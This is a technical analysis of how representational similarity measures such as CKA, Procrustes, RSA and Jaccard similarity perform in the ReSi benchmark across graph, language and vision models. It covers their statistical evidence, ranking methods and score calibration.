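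Accuracy is a much coarser target than either, and similarity measures do not use the labels that determine it. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 inputs. Only the first is right on 60 of them, and only the second is right on another 50. Their accuracies differ by one percentage point, but their predictions differ on at least 110 inputs. The activations may well reflect these 110 differences, but without the labels a measure cannot account for the fact that 100 of them cancel out when accuracies are compared.

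*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are also similar for any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. For example, similarity in recognising the breeds of dogs and cats guarantees similarity in telling dogs from cats, because the breed determines the animal. The theorem gives no guarantee in the other direction, so similarity on a coarse task is weak evidence of similarity on a detailed one.

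### Results on graphs

For graphs, the published results cover 24 measures on ten pairings of architecture and dataset. They contain 239 correlations per target instead of 240 because PWCCA failed on GCN with Flickr. Stars mark the correlations that are significant at the 5% level in a standard test.

| Target | Starred correlations | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 34 of 239 | 22 | 12 |
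| Disagreement | 55 of 239 | 49 | 6 |
| JSD | 79 of 239 | 68 | 11 |

A positive correlation is the desired result. Output difference, measured by JSD, is an easier target than accuracy difference. It has three times as many positive stars and slightly fewer negative ones.

The accuracy results also change sharply from one dataset to another. With GCN, second-order cosine similarity, which compares each input's similarities to its nearest neighbours, has a correlation of 0.54 on Flickr, −0.47 on OGBN-Arxiv and −0.10 on Cora. The first two values are significant at the 1% level, so testing on Flickr alone would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing on OGBN-Arxiv alone. For the same models, the measure's correlations with JSD are all positive, at 0.47, 0.11 and 0.43.

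Averages over the ten graph settings show the same contrast for the four main measures. The table also includes the six language settings, with representations taken from the token that feeds the classifier.

| Measure | Graphs: accuracy | Graphs: disagreement | Graphs: JSD | Language: accuracy | Language: disagreement | Language: JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
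| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| RSA | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Klabunde and colleagues recommend RSA for graphs to anyone who considers output difference the best ground truth. RSA correlates positively with JSD in all ten graph settings, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.63. But its average correlation is no higher than Jaccard similarity's and only slightly higher than Procrustes's.

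On graphs, GULP's average correlation is −0.14 with accuracy difference and only about 0.15 with JSD. These low values are surprising because GULP was designed to capture how differently linear models perform when trained on two representations, which seems close to what these tests measure. One possible reason is that, with the setting ReSi uses, GULP ignores all invertible linear maps.

### Results on language and images

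The language results depend heavily on the dataset. On MNLI, only two of the 72 correlations with accuracy difference are significant, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. Nearly all the other significant correlations are on SST2, where the results also vary by architecture. CKA has a correlation of 0.66 for ALBERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2, but −0.06 for BERT. Six other measures have significant negative correlations for BERT, including PWCCA at −0.33.

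The JSD test is again easier to pass than the accuracy test. Of its 141 correlations, 68 have stars, compared with about 31 for accuracy difference. Part of the gap may come from BERT on SST2, where a correlation as low as 0.15 has a star in the output test. This suggests that the column was computed from about 20 models instead of ten.

The two ways of measuring output difference can also rank different similarity measures first, even for the same models and representations. For BERT on MNLI, SVCCA (a version of CCA that first discards the smallest components) has the highest correlation with JSD (0.47) but a correlation of 0.00 with disagreement. Second-order cosine similarity has the highest correlation with disagreement (0.55) but only 0.16 with JSD. For SmolLM2 on MNLI, CKA has a correlation of only 0.08 with JSD. Aligned cosine similarity, which rotates one representation onto the other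 and averages the cosine similarities of matching rows, has a correlation of 0.66.

For language, Klabunde and colleagues recommend distance correlation, a measure related to CKA that compares tables of Euclidean distances. Its correlation with JSD averages 0.41. Aligned cosine similarity averages 0.46 but does worse on disagreement in most settings, so the recommendation depends on whether the user cares about the models' probabilities or their final answers.

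For images, the measures show little consistent correlation with differences in accuracy. On ImageNet100, testing 22 of them (all except magnitude and uniformity difference) on seven networks gives 154 correlations. Twelve are marked as statistically significant, four of them negative, and chance alone would produce about eight. The correlation for CKA ranges from 0.36 for ResNet18 to −0.26 for the smaller vision transformer and averages 0.01.

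On the output test with ResNet18 on ImageNet100, soft correlation match, which pairs correlated units, has the highest correlation with JSD, at 0.45, followed by Jaccard similarity at 0.36 and CKA at 0.30. Four measures, including all three descriptive statistics, have significantly negative correlations. Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision on this test.

### How much evidence 45 pairs provide

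The stars overstate the evidence because the 45 pairs come from only ten models. For a rough calculation, suppose one model is much less accurate than the other nine, which are nearly equal, so its nine pairs have the largest accuracy differences. Suppose also that one model has an unusual representation, so its nine pairs have the lowest similarities. If they are the same model, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.48, even when everything else is random. For 45 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.38 is enough for two stars, which should mean a chance of one in a hundred. With ten models, the two outliers are the same model by luck one time in ten.

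A better test would randomly reassign the accuracies among the ten models instead of shuffling the 45 pairs. It would then recompute all the differences and check how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. Each shuffle would preserve the dependence between pairs that share a model.

Ding and colleagues use each model other than the reference in only one comparison. This reduces the dependence between comparisons but does not remove it, because models that share a pretraining seed are still related. Ding and colleagues point out that this dependence makes the standard p-values invalid for their hardest tasks. Correcting the p-values would tend to make them larger, so the paper's conclusion that the measures fail would stand.

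ReSi's significance stars also seem flawed for measures whose score depends on which representation comes first. For most measures, stars begin at about 0.29, the 5% threshold for 45 values. But PWCCA and linear regression have stars at 0.22 and 0.21, close to the threshold for 90 values. The calculation probably treated the two directions of each pair as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger without adding any models.

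The number of correlations is a separate problem. If none of the measures tracked accuracy, about 12 of the 239 graph correlations (5%) would still have stars, with about six in each direction. The table has 12 negative stars, twice as many as expected. If false alarms are equally common in the positive direction, they account for about 12 of the 22 positive stars, leaving about ten.

Even those ten may not be separate findings, because all the correlations in one setting use the same ten models and many of the measures are closely related. Ten of the 22 positive stars come from GCN on Flickr, and another six come from GraphSAGE on Flickr. Orthogonal Procrustes and the angular shape metric order the pairs identically, so whenever one earns a star, the other does too. A single unusual GCN model could raise many of these correlations together.

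By the same arithmetic, the evidence from the output test is stronger. JSD on graphs has 68 positive stars and 11 negative ones, so false alarms would have to be heavily skewed toward positive to explain the result. The measures track output differences to some extent, but the evidence that they track accuracy differences between seeds is weak. ReSi's overall ranking still gives the accuracy settings full weight.

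### The price of varying only the seed

Klabunde and colleagues limited these two tests to models that differ only in their training seed. Otherwise, a measure might reflect differences in architecture or training data rather than differences in the models' predictions. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) also tests whether differences in behaviour match differences in representation, but across different architectures.

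The drawback is that changing the seed usually has little effect on accuracy, so the differences that the accuracy test ranks fall in a narrow range. Cora's test set has 1,000 inputs. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about one percentage point. A different sample of test inputs could easily change which pairs of models have the larger differences.

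The results of Ding and colleagues fit this explanation. The correlations were high when differences in depth or deleted components changed accuracy a lot, moderate when changing the fine-tuning seed made HANS accuracy vary by nearly 60 points, and close to zero for image networks that differed only in seed. ReSi's accuracy test resembles the last case, so its low correlations don't show that the measures would miss a large loss of accuracy.

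ReSi also compares all pairs of models, including two weak ones. Two weak models that make different mistakes have similar accuracies but dissimilar representations, which lowers the correlation even for a good measure. This may explain some of the negative values, although a few unusual models could also produce them.

### The classifier or the representation

Two models' predictions can differ because of their final classifiers, even when their representations are the same. Suppose two models have identical last-layer representations but slightly different classifier weights. Some inputs near the decision boundary get different labels, so the output test counts the models as different and lowers the score of a measure that correctly reports identical representations. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that grounding by prediction cannot separate differences in the representation from differences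 in the classifier.

Conversely, two models with different representations can make the same predictions if their classifiers compensate. Klabunde and colleagues add in their survey that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs could expose differences. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe study this separation between function and representation in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly.

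Ding and colleagues trained a new probe on each representation, which takes the model's own classifier out of the comparison. But the probe may use information that the model does not use, a problem Hayne and colleagues identified. The model's own predictions reflect the information it uses, but they depend on its classifier as well as the representation.

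## Tests against the order of layers

The order of a network's layers is known whatever the network has learned, so it provides a ground truth that doesn't depend on predictions. Kornblith and colleagues used this order in 2019 to match layers across networks, and ReSi uses it to compare layers within a single network. Some measures do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Matching layers across seeds

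Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. The test left out the last of the ten layers, which holds the class scores, so guessing would succeed about one time in nine, or 11%.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
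| CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA without its normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

PWCCA does no better than guessing. The mean CCA correlation does far worse, so it must systematically give the wrong layers higher scores. The third row shows how much CKA depends on its denominator. Without it, layers with large activations score highly against every layer. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with five models and also found that CKA matched every layer to its counterpart.

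The result does not hold for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on ten translation models whose encoders have 12 sublayers, taking representations at four points within each sublayer. All the measures did better than chance, and PWCCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. PWCCA's success rate ranged from 87% to 96%, compared with 74% to 96% for CKA. The success rate of linear regression was 84% at one point and 37% at another.

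Layer width is a likely reason for the difference. CCA finds high correlations more easily when a layer has many units relative to the number of inputs. The first layers of the convolutional network hold 16,384 values per image, and later layers hold far fewer. The transformer's sublayers all have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens as inputs.

### Comparing layers within one network

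ReSi drops the second network and expects similarity to fall with distance, because more transformations separate distant layers. Its conformity rate checks that no pair of layers is more similar than a pair it encloses. Suppose a measure gives a four-layer network these similarities:

| Pair of layers | Steps apart | Similarity | Must be at least as similar as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 0.60 | 1–3, 1–4 |
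| 2–3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1–3, 2–4, 1–4 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 0.90 | 2–4, 1–4 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 0.55 | 1–4 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 0.85 | 1–4 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 0.50 | – |

All nine comparisons hold, so the conformity rate is 1. Layers 1 and 2 are neighbours but less similar than layers 2 and 4, which is allowed because neither pair encloses the other.

The Spearman correlation that accompanies the conformity rate is defined more strictly. It relates similarity to the number of steps across all pairs, so it penalises the sharp change between layers 1 and 2. With its sign flipped so that higher is better, it is 0.77 here.

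The published correlations don't quite fit this definition. Pairs the same number of steps apart share a rank, so a five-layer network can't score above 0.95 unless the measure gives those pairs identical similarities. Yet the tables contain many values of 1.00. Such values would be possible if a correlation were calculated separately for each starting layer and the results were averaged. The four-layer network would then score 1, because similarity falls steadily with distance from each starting layer.

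### Where to read a layer

The test assumes that each representation contains everything the next one is computed from. Skip connections can break this assumption. In a residual block, the network adds the block's input to its output, so a representation taken inside the block lacks what the skip connection carries.

Kornblith and colleagues saw the effect in a 62-layer ResNet. The outputs of its blocks resembled one another, but activations inside the blocks did not, which produced a grid pattern in the CKA scores. Their translation models showed a similar pattern, because attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than the feed-forward sublayers between them. ReSi avoids these patterns by taking representations only after complete residual or transformer blocks. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also treats a whole ResNet block as one layer.

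ReSi's usual graph networks are too shallow for this test. They have at most two inner layers, which form a single pair and leave no other pair to compare it with. Klabunde and colleagues therefore trained five new models per setting, each with five inner layers. They didn't use more layers because accuracy dropped sharply in deeper networks.

BERT and ALBERT each supply 13 representations, one from the embedding layer and one from each of 12 blocks. The embedding layer is a poor reference point when the test uses only the special token that the classifier reads. The token's activations there do not yet depend on the rest of the sentence, so they are the same for every input. Centring them leaves a matrix of zeros, for which CKA is undefined. Averaging over all tokens avoids this.

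Convolutional networks need the most processing because their layers produce grids of activations that shrink with depth. The team used only the last six layers, where the grids on ImageNet100 are at most 28 by 28, and averaged them down to 7 by 7. They then gave each channel a separate column for each of the 49 positions. A ResNet18 layer with 512 channels therefore becomes a matrix with 25,088 columns but only 5,000 rows on ImageNet100.

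Some measures need more rows than columns, or take too long on matrices this wide. For these, the team treated the positions as extra rows and kept every 49th row. When one of the two layers had no grid, as at the end of the network, they averaged the other layer over all its grid positions. They call the procedure suboptimal and attribute this to the measures' limitations.

This processing may explain part of a gap between PWCCA and RSA scores, because PWCCA needs more rows than columns and so was probably computed on different matrices from the same network. The grids also differ between datasets. At the depth where ImageNet100 images leave a 28 by 28 grid, the 32 by 32 pixel images in CIFAR-100 leave a 4 by 4 grid, which is too small to need averaging down.

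### Near-perfect scores and sharp reversals

On some networks, most measures pass. The Spearman correlation is 1.00 for 17 of the 24 measures with GraphSAGE on Cora, for 18 with GAT on Cora, and for 21 with the larger vision transformer on ImageNet100. Those 21 include magnitude difference, which compares only the lengths of the two average rows. A measure can therefore pass without comparing the networks' responses to individual inputs, as long as some property of the activations changes steadily with depth.

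Other networks separate the measures sharply.

| Measure | GraphSAGE, Flickr | GAT, Flickr | BERT, SST2 | ResNet18, ImageNet100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| CKA | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| RSA | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
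| Jaccard similarity | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Eigenspace overlap score | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but barely detects the layer order in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet100, where distance correlation and RSA score 0.97. Those two measures score only 0.07 when ResNet18 is trained on CIFAR-100. RSA does better than Jaccard similarity on ImageNet100 but worse on CIFAR-100, so results from one dataset are not enough to choose between them for ResNets.

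PWCCA gets a perfect score on BERT in this test, even though Ding and colleagues found that it could not match BERT's layers across seeds. Layers of one network share many small directions that came from the same random start, and this shared detail fades gradually with depth. Networks with different seeds don't share these directions. A measure that gives weight to small directions can therefore order the layers of one network well and still fail to find the matching layer in another.

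The eigenspace overlap score measures the overlap between the spaces that two representations span and divides it by the number of columns in the wider representation. When the widths differ, the score cannot exceed the ratio of the smaller width to the larger. ResNet18 doubles its number of channels from one stage to the next, so some of the measure's success there may come from width alone. Width cannot explain all of its results, because the last layers of VGG19 all have the same number of channels, and the measure scores 1.00 there on ImageNet100 but 0.06 on CIFAR-100.

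On ResNet18 with ImageNet100, seven measures have the same two scores, a conformity rate of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.55. They include Orthogonal Procrustes, linear regression and all three neighbourhood measures. The formulas for these measures have little in common, so they are unlikely to produce the same errors independently. The shared scores may come from a real irregularity in the networks, or from the different treatment of the layer without a grid.

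### Whether distant layers must differ

A later layer can undo what an earlier one did, so the number of transformations between two layers does not determine how different their representations are. Suppose layer 1 has two uncorrelated units with equal variance. Layer 2 multiplies the first unit by ten, and layer 3 divides it by ten. Layers 1 and 3 are then identical, with a CKA of 1, but the CKA between layers 1 and 2 is 0.71. CKA fails the test even though it describes all three layers correctly. CCA ignores the stretching and gives every pair a similarity of 1, so it passes because ties count as passing.

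*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats a network's layers as successive points on a path. ReSi's test relies on the assumption that this path keeps moving away from where it started, but a path can bend back, even when the measure is a proper distance. The triangle inequality, which *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes some existing measures violate, requires only that the distance from layer 1 to layer 3 be at most the sum of the two steps between them. The distance can still be smaller than either step.

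Training also affects whether the order appears. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) measured CKA between the modules of a network as it learned. In the first few epochs, module 4 was highly similar to modules 5, 6 and 7. The expected order appeared only later, with module 5 the most similar to module 4 and module 7 the least. The number of transformations between the modules was the same throughout, so it alone cannot produce the order.

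Many trained networks also have long runs of layers that barely differ. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper and found that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found almost the same representation structure in every layer of a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, while the layers of a model trained on labels differed from one another. The order within such a run depends on tiny differences, so a measure can fail the test even though it correctly reports that the layers are alike.

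A few inputs can produce a run of layers with high CKA. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced high CKA within a block of layers to their first principal component, which a few images dominated. These images had similar background colours, which changed with the seed. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that high CKA shows only that layers preserve a similar geometry, so they may still change their input.

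Sharp changes between neighbouring layers are common too. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) tracked CKA between consecutive layers and found low values around layers 4 to 6 of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-100, while ResNets changed more gradually from block to block. A measure can still have a perfect conformity rate when there is a sharp change, but the change lowers a correlation computed over all pairs of layers.

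A low score can therefore come from the measure, the network or the extraction, and comparing scores across measures can suggest which. GULP scores 0.45 on BERT with SST2, where most other measures score above 0.9, so the measure is the likely cause. With GAT on Flickr, only three of the 24 measures reach 0.95, although most have perfect scores with GAT on Cora. The layers of the Flickr networks may really be out of order by most definitions of similarity, in which case the low scores are correct.

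Checking this requires evidence from outside the similarity measures, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer. When Kornblith and colleagues trained such classifiers on their very deep network, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the layers, which agreed with the high CKA among the later layers. The same check on ReSi's networks could show where the layers stop adding useful information, although a layer can change the geometry of a representation without changing a classifier's accuracy.

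## The overall ranking and why no measure wins everywhere

Klabunde and colleagues order the measures by median rank within each domain, and no measure leads in all three. CKA comes first in language but eighth in vision and 11th on graphs. Jaccard similarity comes first in vision. The neighbourhood measures Jaccard, second-order cosine similarity and rank similarity do well on graphs. Rank similarity also depends on the order of the shared neighbours.

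Orthogonal Procrustes ranks in the upper half in every domain. It was also the most consistent of the three measures that Ding and colleagues compared. RSA and SVCCA are widely used, but neither stands out overall. Most measures' ranks vary widely between settings, so a measure with a good median rank can still do poorly in many of them.

The alignment, RSM and neighbourhood families of measures do better than the CCA, topological and descriptive-statistic families, but the weaker families still do very well in some settings. In the augmentation test with GraphSAGE on Flickr, representation topology divergence, a topological measure, has an AUPRC of 1.00, and no other measure exceeds 0.93. In the label test with BERT on SST2, concentricity difference scores 0.96, compared with 0.59 for CKA. Concentricity difference is a descriptive statistic that compares only how closely each network's representations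 point in the same direction as their average.

### Recommendations and running times

Klabunde and colleagues make one set of recommendations based on all six tests and another for users who care only about output difference.

| Domain | All six tests | Output difference only |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Neighbourhood measures | RSA |
| Language | CKA or distance correlation | Distance correlation |
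| Vision | Jaccard similarity | Jaccard similarity |

They also advise users with a specific question to look at the test closest to it, which can change which measure they should choose. Suppose someone wants to know whether two language models rely on the same misleading cue. CKA is the general recommendation, but in the shortcut test with BERT on SST2, it has an AUPRC of 0.38, while all three neighbourhood measures have 0.64.

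Running time can also affect the choice, because the averages for the 24 measures differ by several orders of magnitude. Many measures compare every pair of inputs, so doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the work. For 10,000 inputs, RSA computes about 50 million similarities per network and ranks them. Linear CKA can avoid this by comparing units instead of inputs. With 256 units in each network, its numerator needs a table of only 65,536 entries.

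The topological measures are particularly slow to compute. ReSi computes representation topology divergence on ten samples of 500 inputs instead of the full set. Even so, this measure and IMD, the other topological measure, have no scores in some language settings because the calculation took too long.

### Ranking one network by hand

To illustrate the ranking, the table gives four measures' scores in the six tests for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, with their ranks among the four in brackets. Tied measures all receive the best rank.

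| Test | CKA | Jaccard | RSA | Orthogonal Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.36 (1) | −0.11 (4) | 0.06 (3) | 0.21 (2) |
| Output difference (JSD) | 0.30 (2) | 0.36 (1) | 0.12 (4) | 0.24 (3) |
| Label randomisation | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.75 (3) | 0.72 (4) |
| Shortcut affinity | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Augmentation | 0.90 (2) | 0.79 (3) | 0.98 (1) | 0.71 (4) |
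| Layer monotonicity | 0.87 (2) | 0.55 (3) | 0.97 (1) | 0.55 (3) |
| Mean rank | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

CKA ranks first here, although Jaccard ranks first in the vision domain as a whole. CKA never ranks below second. Most of Jaccard's deficit comes from the accuracy test, where the evidence is weakest.

The order of the other three depends on how ties are ranked. If tied measures each received the average of the places they occupy, as is common in statistics, all four measures would rank 2.5 in the shortcut test. RSA would then move ahead of Jaccard, with a mean rank of 2.4 compared with 2.6.

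A measure's rank also depends on which other measures are included. The next table ranks the same scores among all 24 measures, treating scores that match to two decimals as ties.

| Measure | Mean rank among 4 | Mean rank among 24 | Median rank among 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity | 2.2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| RSA | 2.2 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 2.8 | 7.5 | 6 |

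RSA ranks ahead of Procrustes among the four measures but behind it among the 24, even though no score has changed. Its weak results in the two prediction tests now count against it much more, because many other measures lie between it and the leaders. The order also depends on whether the mean or median rank is used. Distance correlation has a median rank of 1.5, ahead of CKA's 2, but a mean rank of 2.8, just behind CKA's 2.7.

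### Why the winners change

One reason is that the measures respond to different parts of a representation. The eigenspace overlap score gives equal weight to every direction the representation spans, however little the inputs vary along it. In the GraphSAGE networks trained on Flickr, the last hidden layer has 256 units, and the shortcut encodes one of seven classes. If the shortcut completely replaced seven of the 256 directions, the overlap score would fall by only about 0.03 (7/256), which random differences between seeds could easily hide. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so it would change a lot if the seven were among them.

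The results fit this explanation. The eigenspace overlap score has an AUPRC of 0.43 in that shortcut test, compared with 1.00 for CKA. But on the same architecture and dataset, the overlap score orders the layers perfectly and CKA does not.

Another reason is that the tests treat differences between seeds in opposite ways. A measure scores well on the accuracy and output tests if it orders those differences correctly, but on the group tests if it rates them as smaller than differences in training.

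Suppose a measure's distances between seeds range from 0.1 to 0.3 and match the differences in output, and a change in training adds 0.5 to each distance. Pairs within a group are then at most 0.3 apart and pairs from different groups at least 0.6 apart, so the measure passes both kinds of test. If the distances between seeds range from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, the measure still does perfectly on the output test, but some pairs within a group are further apart than some pairs from different groups. A measure unaffected by the seed separates the groups perfectly but gives all the pairs in the output test the same score.

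GraphSAGE on Flickr shows a similar contrast.

| Measure | Output test: correlation with JSD | Label test: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| RSM norm difference | −0.04 | 0.92 |
| Permutation Procrustes | −0.10 | 0.90 |

RSM norm difference subtracts one network's table of distances between inputs from the other's and measures the size of the result. Permutation Procrustes fits one representation to the other by reordering its units, without rotation. The two best measures on the output test do poorly on the label test, and the label test's two best show no useful relation to output differences.

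Sensitivity to seeds may be only part of the explanation. In the graph version of the label test, each seed also had its own random labels, so two networks trained entirely on random labels memorised different labels. There is little reason to expect their representations to have the same shape, but their activations may still be similar in size. RSM norm difference and permutation Procrustes depend on size, whereas Orthogonal Procrustes and RSA do not.

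CKA does reasonably well on both tests, so the conflict between them is not absolute.

### What preprocessing changes

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from comparing two versions of the same measure. The Procrustes size-and-shape distance is Orthogonal Procrustes without the scaling to norm 1. Writing a and b for the norms of the two centred representations, the formulas give

$$d_{\text{size-and-shape}}^{2}=(a-b)^{2}+ab\,d_{\text{Orthogonal Procrustes}}^{2}$$

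The first term is the difference in size, and the second is the difference in shape multiplied by the sizes. If one representation is a copy of the other at twice the scale, Orthogonal Procrustes gives a distance of 0, but the size-and-shape distance equals the norm of the smaller representation.

The next table averages the two measures' scores over all the graph settings. Every graph setting in the group tests has three groups, so averaging their AUPRC values is reasonable.

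| Test on graphs | Orthogonal Procrustes | Size-and-shape distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Output difference (JSD) | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Label randomisation | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut affinity | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Augmentation | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Layer monotonicity | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Removing the size of the activations raises the average correlation with output difference from 0.03 to 0.26. Among models that differ only in seed, size seems to be mostly noise. But it helps identify models trained with different labels or augmentation. On OGBN-Arxiv, the size-and-shape distance separates the augmentation groups perfectly for all three architectures, while Orthogonal Procrustes scores between 0.72 and 0.74.

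Keeping the size raises the AUPRC from 0.49 to 0.86 in the label test with BERT on SST2, but lowers it from 0.71 to 0.58 in the augmentation test with ResNet18 on ImageNet100.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that if normalisation consistently worsens a measure's results, the size of the activations may carry meaning. They did not test other forms of preprocessing systematically, or other parameter settings. ReSi's ranks therefore apply only to the versions of the measures it tested, and other versions could rank differently.

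### Duplicates, ties and weights

Some of the 24 measures are not really separate competitors. Orthogonal Procrustes and the angular shape metric always tie because both depend only on c, the largest inner product that any rotation or reflection can produce between the two normalised representations:

$$d=\sqrt{2-2c},\qquad \theta=\arccos c$$

$$\text{so}\qquad d=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}=2\sin(\theta/2)$$

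Since θ lies between 0 and 90 degrees, the distance d always rises with θ.

Counting one measure twice can change the order of others. In the ResNet18 example, Procrustes has a mean rank of 7.5 among the 24 measures and RSA has 7.7. Removing the angular shape metric, which duplicates Procrustes, moves RSA up one place in each of the two prediction tests and puts it ahead with a mean rank of 7.3. Procrustes stays at 7.5 because it never ranked below the angular shape metric.

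The eigenspace overlap score and GULP are also close to being duplicates. ReSi sets GULP's regularisation weight to 0. If two representations have the same width D, their columns are linearly independent and both measures use the same preprocessing, the definitions reduce to

$$\text{GULP}^{2}=2D\,(1-\text{EOS})$$

where EOS is the eigenspace overlap score. One then falls exactly as the other rises. In practice ReSi preprocesses the rows differently for GULP, and the widths can differ in the layer test, so the ranks do not always match. With GraphSAGE on Flickr, however, their scores differ by no more than 0.01 in any of the six tests.

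The tie rule favours measures that do well on easy tests. Twelve measures tied for first place in the ResNet18 shortcut test, and this counts as much towards each measure's median as being the only winner of a difficult test.

The domains also differ in size, with 82 settings in vision, 59 in graphs and 34 in language. Pooling all 175 would give vision almost half the weight, which is a good reason to keep the domains separate. But CKA's first place in language is then based on the fewest settings, all from three architectures and two sentence-classification tasks. A change in a few of those settings could alter the order, and the ranking has no margin of error to show how likely that is.

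Within each domain, about two thirds of the settings come from the four tests whose ground truth the team set up in advance. The overall ranking therefore depends more on recognising training groups and layer order than on tracking predictions. Weighting the two kinds of grounding equally could change the ranking.

### Whether a universal winner is possible

Klabunde and colleagues summarise these results under the heading "No Free Lunch". In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to theorems showing that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. ReSi's finding, by contrast, is an observation about 24 measures on a particular collection of tests, and it does not rule out a future measure that leads every domain.

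The accuracy and output tests use the same models, and a measure gives each pair of models only one score. If accuracy difference and output difference put the pairs in different orders, no measure can match both perfectly. If the two orders were uncorrelated, no measure could have a correlation above 0.71 with both. Correlation is the cosine of an angle, so uncorrelated orders correspond to perpendicular directions. The direction halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71.

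Despite this limit, one measure could still rank first on both tests, because it only has to score better than the other measures. The more practical obstacle is that the two tests depend on different information. The size of the activations helps to separate some training groups but adds noise to comparisons between seeds. A single formula would have to use size in one case and ignore it in the other, even though its input in both cases is a pair of activation matrices.

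### Why a good rank does not make a raw score meaningful

ReSi tests whether a measure puts pairs of models in the right order, so it does not show whether a score of 0.8 is high. If every CKA score were replaced by 0.9 + 0.1 × CKA, unrelated representations could score above 0.9, but the order of the pairs and every measure's rank in ReSi would stay the same.

This matters when researchers compare models of different sizes, because CKA's chance score rises with width. For independent random representations with n inputs and d units that all vary equally, a rough calculation gives

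$$\text{chance CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, the CKA of two unrelated random representations is 0.5. With eight times as many units, it is 0.89. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers these values, but CKA still increases with width. Gröger and colleagues proved that this also happens when two random representations are partly related. If the number of inputs stays fixed, their CKA approaches 1 as they become wider, even though the true value stays the same.

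Neighbourhood measures have a much lower chance score. Gröger and colleagues used mutual k-nearest neighbours, which is closely related to Jaccard similarity but divides the number of shared neighbours by k. Its chance score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, regardless of the representations' width.

Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score tends to be larger even when none of the layers are related.

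To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues use the scores from many random shuffles of the rows to set a threshold, τ, that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, suppose a wide pair of networks has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a narrow pair has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.33, so the narrow pair ranks as more similar after calibration. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the method applies the same shuffle to every layer and takes the maximum again, so that the threshold also accounts for the search over layers.

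Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The earlier claim of convergence was based on similarity rising with the language model's capability. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with that capability before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
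| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

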